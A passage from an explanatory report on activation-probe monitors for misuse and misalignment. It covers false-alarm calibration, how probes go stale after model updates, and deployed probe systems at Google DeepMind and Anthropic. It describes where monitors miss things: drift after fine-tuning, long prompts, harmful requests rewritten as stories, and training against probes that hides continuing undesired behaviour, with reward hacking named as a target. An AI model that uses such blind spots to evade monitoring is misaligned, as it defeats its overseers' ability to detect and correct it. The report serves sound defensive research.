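The 10% thresholds on AgentDojo failed in another way, by flagging 18.7% to 20.0% of harmless cases. If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the activation monitor would have had only about a 0.2% chance of producing so many false alarms. The two sets contained different user tasks, and that shift was apparently enough to roughly double the intended rate. The text monitor had the same problem, as did the detector that flagged harmless Swahili conversations.

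False alarms can also be concentrated in one kind of task, which an overall rate doesn't show. At the 5% setting, both of the text monitor's false alarms on AgentDojo came from tasks in the workplace chat program Slack, so its false positive rate was 14.3% on harmless Slack cases but 2.7% overall.

For the web agent, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration, too few to set a threshold under the rules, even at the 10% setting. Without a threshold, the monitors never raised an alarm, so reporting a 0% false positive rate would have been true but very misleading.

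Gao had set a target in advance of 80% recall at both settings, and none of the monitors met it. The AgentDojo and web-agent tests each used one small model and had slightly fewer cases than planned, so they are weak evidence about activation monitors in general. They more strongly support the conclusion that a good AUROC can't replace a test at the intended threshold.

Training a probe specifically for low false positive rates may help. Gao trained one refusal probe for rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its recall at the 10% setting rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt for the 5% setting lowered recall from 71.9% to 57.4%, so the approach isn't reliable yet.

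### When an update makes a probe stale

A text monitor that reads only prompts works as well after a model update as before, because the prompts don't depend on the model's weights. A probe depends on how one version of the model represents things, so it may become less accurate when developers update the model without updating the probe, as they often do.

Suppose a probe reads only the first of two activations and raises an alarm when that activation exceeds 1. Before a model update, harmless prompts are near (0, 0) and harmful ones are near (2, 0), so the probe works well. After the update, harmful prompts are near (0.6, 1.9). They are still about as far from the harmless ones, and a new probe could separate the two groups equally well, but the old probe gives the harmful prompts a score of about 0.6 and raises no alarm.

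*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning causes changes of this general kind. It compared base models with the chat models made from them, using sparse autoencoders trained on the base models. The autoencoders still reconstructed the chat models' activations fairly well, so most of the old features remained useful, but the features became active in different situations. On tokens where the two models' activations differed clearly, only 10% to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both.

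Galichin and colleagues listed the 64 features that reacted most to harmful requests in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, and only five features were on both lists. Removing a direction built from the chat model's features cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing one built from the base model's features cut it only to about 70%. They did not test monitors, but a probe built on the base model could plausibly rely on features that have little to do with refusal in the chat model.

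Comparing overall activations may not reveal such a change. Chopra (2026) reports in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* that activations before and after fine-tuning have very high cosine similarity even when the underlying sparse features differ significantly.

The losses for actual monitors can be large. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, updated the models in up to twelve ways, and retested the unchanged probes, giving 2,520 cases across models, updates, layers, probe types and random seeds. Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, reduced AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA did so in 43%, and fine-tuning an already quantized model in 54%. In about one case in seven after fine-tuning, AUROC fell below 0.70, which Duan considered unusable.

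Some probes were much more fragile than others. The table gives medians over all the updates, including the mostly harmless quantization.

| What the probe detects | AUROC before | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at a 1% false positive rate | Cases where AUROC fell by 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.85 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57% |
| Harmful requests | 0.95 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 36% |
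| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21% |
| Unsafe requests among safe ones that resemble them | 0.99 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 8% |

When false alarms must be rare, a small fall in AUROC can again hide a serious loss of recall. The high-stakes probe's AUROC fell by only 0.014, but its recall fell by nearly 12 points. The recall figure assumes a threshold that gives 1% false positives on the updated model. An operator who kept the old threshold could unknowingly have a different false positive rate as well.

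All these probes read prompts. In a smaller check of 12 cases, Duan found that AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes on responses, compared with 0.030 for probes on prompts. This difference matters here despite the small sample, because monitors for misalignment often have to read responses.

Most of the information survived the updates. Probes trained afresh on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. The operator runs the same prompts through both versions of the model and fits a matrix A that turns the new activations h′ into approximations of the old ones, h:

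A h′ ≈ h.

The old probe then takes A h′ as input instead of h′. This repaired all 111 stale cases in a further test, where a repair meant recovering at least half of the lost AUROC or getting it back above 0.70. For the fragile personal-information probe, it recovered nearly all of the lost AUROC. The method requires a copy of the old model. Making new activations look like old ones might also remove signs that the update made the model misaligned, which Duan did not test, so a team that monitors drift would be wise to measure it on the raw activations.

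Training can also make a model's activations less informative to a monitor. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that an unchanged probe's score can fall while the undesired behaviour continues.

### Probes in working systems

In 2026, at least three large AI companies described their use of activation probes. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) puts probes first, as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and a human response. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes meant to detect reward hacking in real time and at scale. The most detailed figures, from Google and Anthropic, concern misuse (a user trying to get dangerous help from the model) rather than misalignment, but the problems of rare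 cases and changing inputs are the same for both.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of them on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens and contained a harmful request alongside large amounts of ordinary code. The table gives the share of attacks missed and the share of harmless prompts flagged.

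| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, which gives some tokens more weight | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Probe that uses only the highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.8% |
| Probe that uses the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
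| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reading the text | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Averaging scores over the whole prompt fails because a 100-token request makes up only about 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt. Taking the highest score solves this but raises more false alarms, because one of the 900,000 tokens is likely to score high by chance, just as an agent's false alarms add up over many steps. Averaging over ten tokens before taking the highest score was a good compromise. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Text monitors had trouble with long prompts too, and the smallest one missed more than half of the attacks.

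The researchers set thresholds by minimising a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. The probe they selected, which used ten-token stretches, still flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. At that rate, a million such prompts would produce 7,000 false alarms.

The probe's main advantage was that it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier. Its weighted error was 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Error was slightly lower than with either alone when the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to Flash. The cost saving is clear, but the differences in error are uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap.

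Anthropic uses a similar arrangement against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that scores each exchange from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations as the model writes. If the score is high enough, a text classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%. In the example of a million responses, the whole system's rate would produce 500 alarms, of which at most 100 could be correct.

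Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds about 1% to compute and refuses far fewer harmless queries than the first generation, which added 23.7% and refused 0.38% of harmless queries. The lower refusal rate did not come from the probe, since an intermediate system with two text classifiers and no probe flagged only 0.036% of traffic. That system took about eight times as much compute to run.

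The probe also caught attacks that text classifiers missed. On about 7,000 exchanges from people paid to attack the system, its scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe with one text classifier stopped more attacks than averaging the two text classifiers. This is good evidence that activations can improve a text monitor in practice. But part of the gain may have come from using a different and probably more capable model, since the probe read Claude Sonnet 4's activations and neither text classifier was based on that model.

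Anthropic argues that a model's internal representations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its output. Attackers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts on the combined system, compared with five in 569,000 attempts on the system with two text classifiers. With so few successes, the difference could easily be due to chance. In Google's tests, however, the selected probe missed 42% of harmful requests that a language model had rewritten as stories, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.
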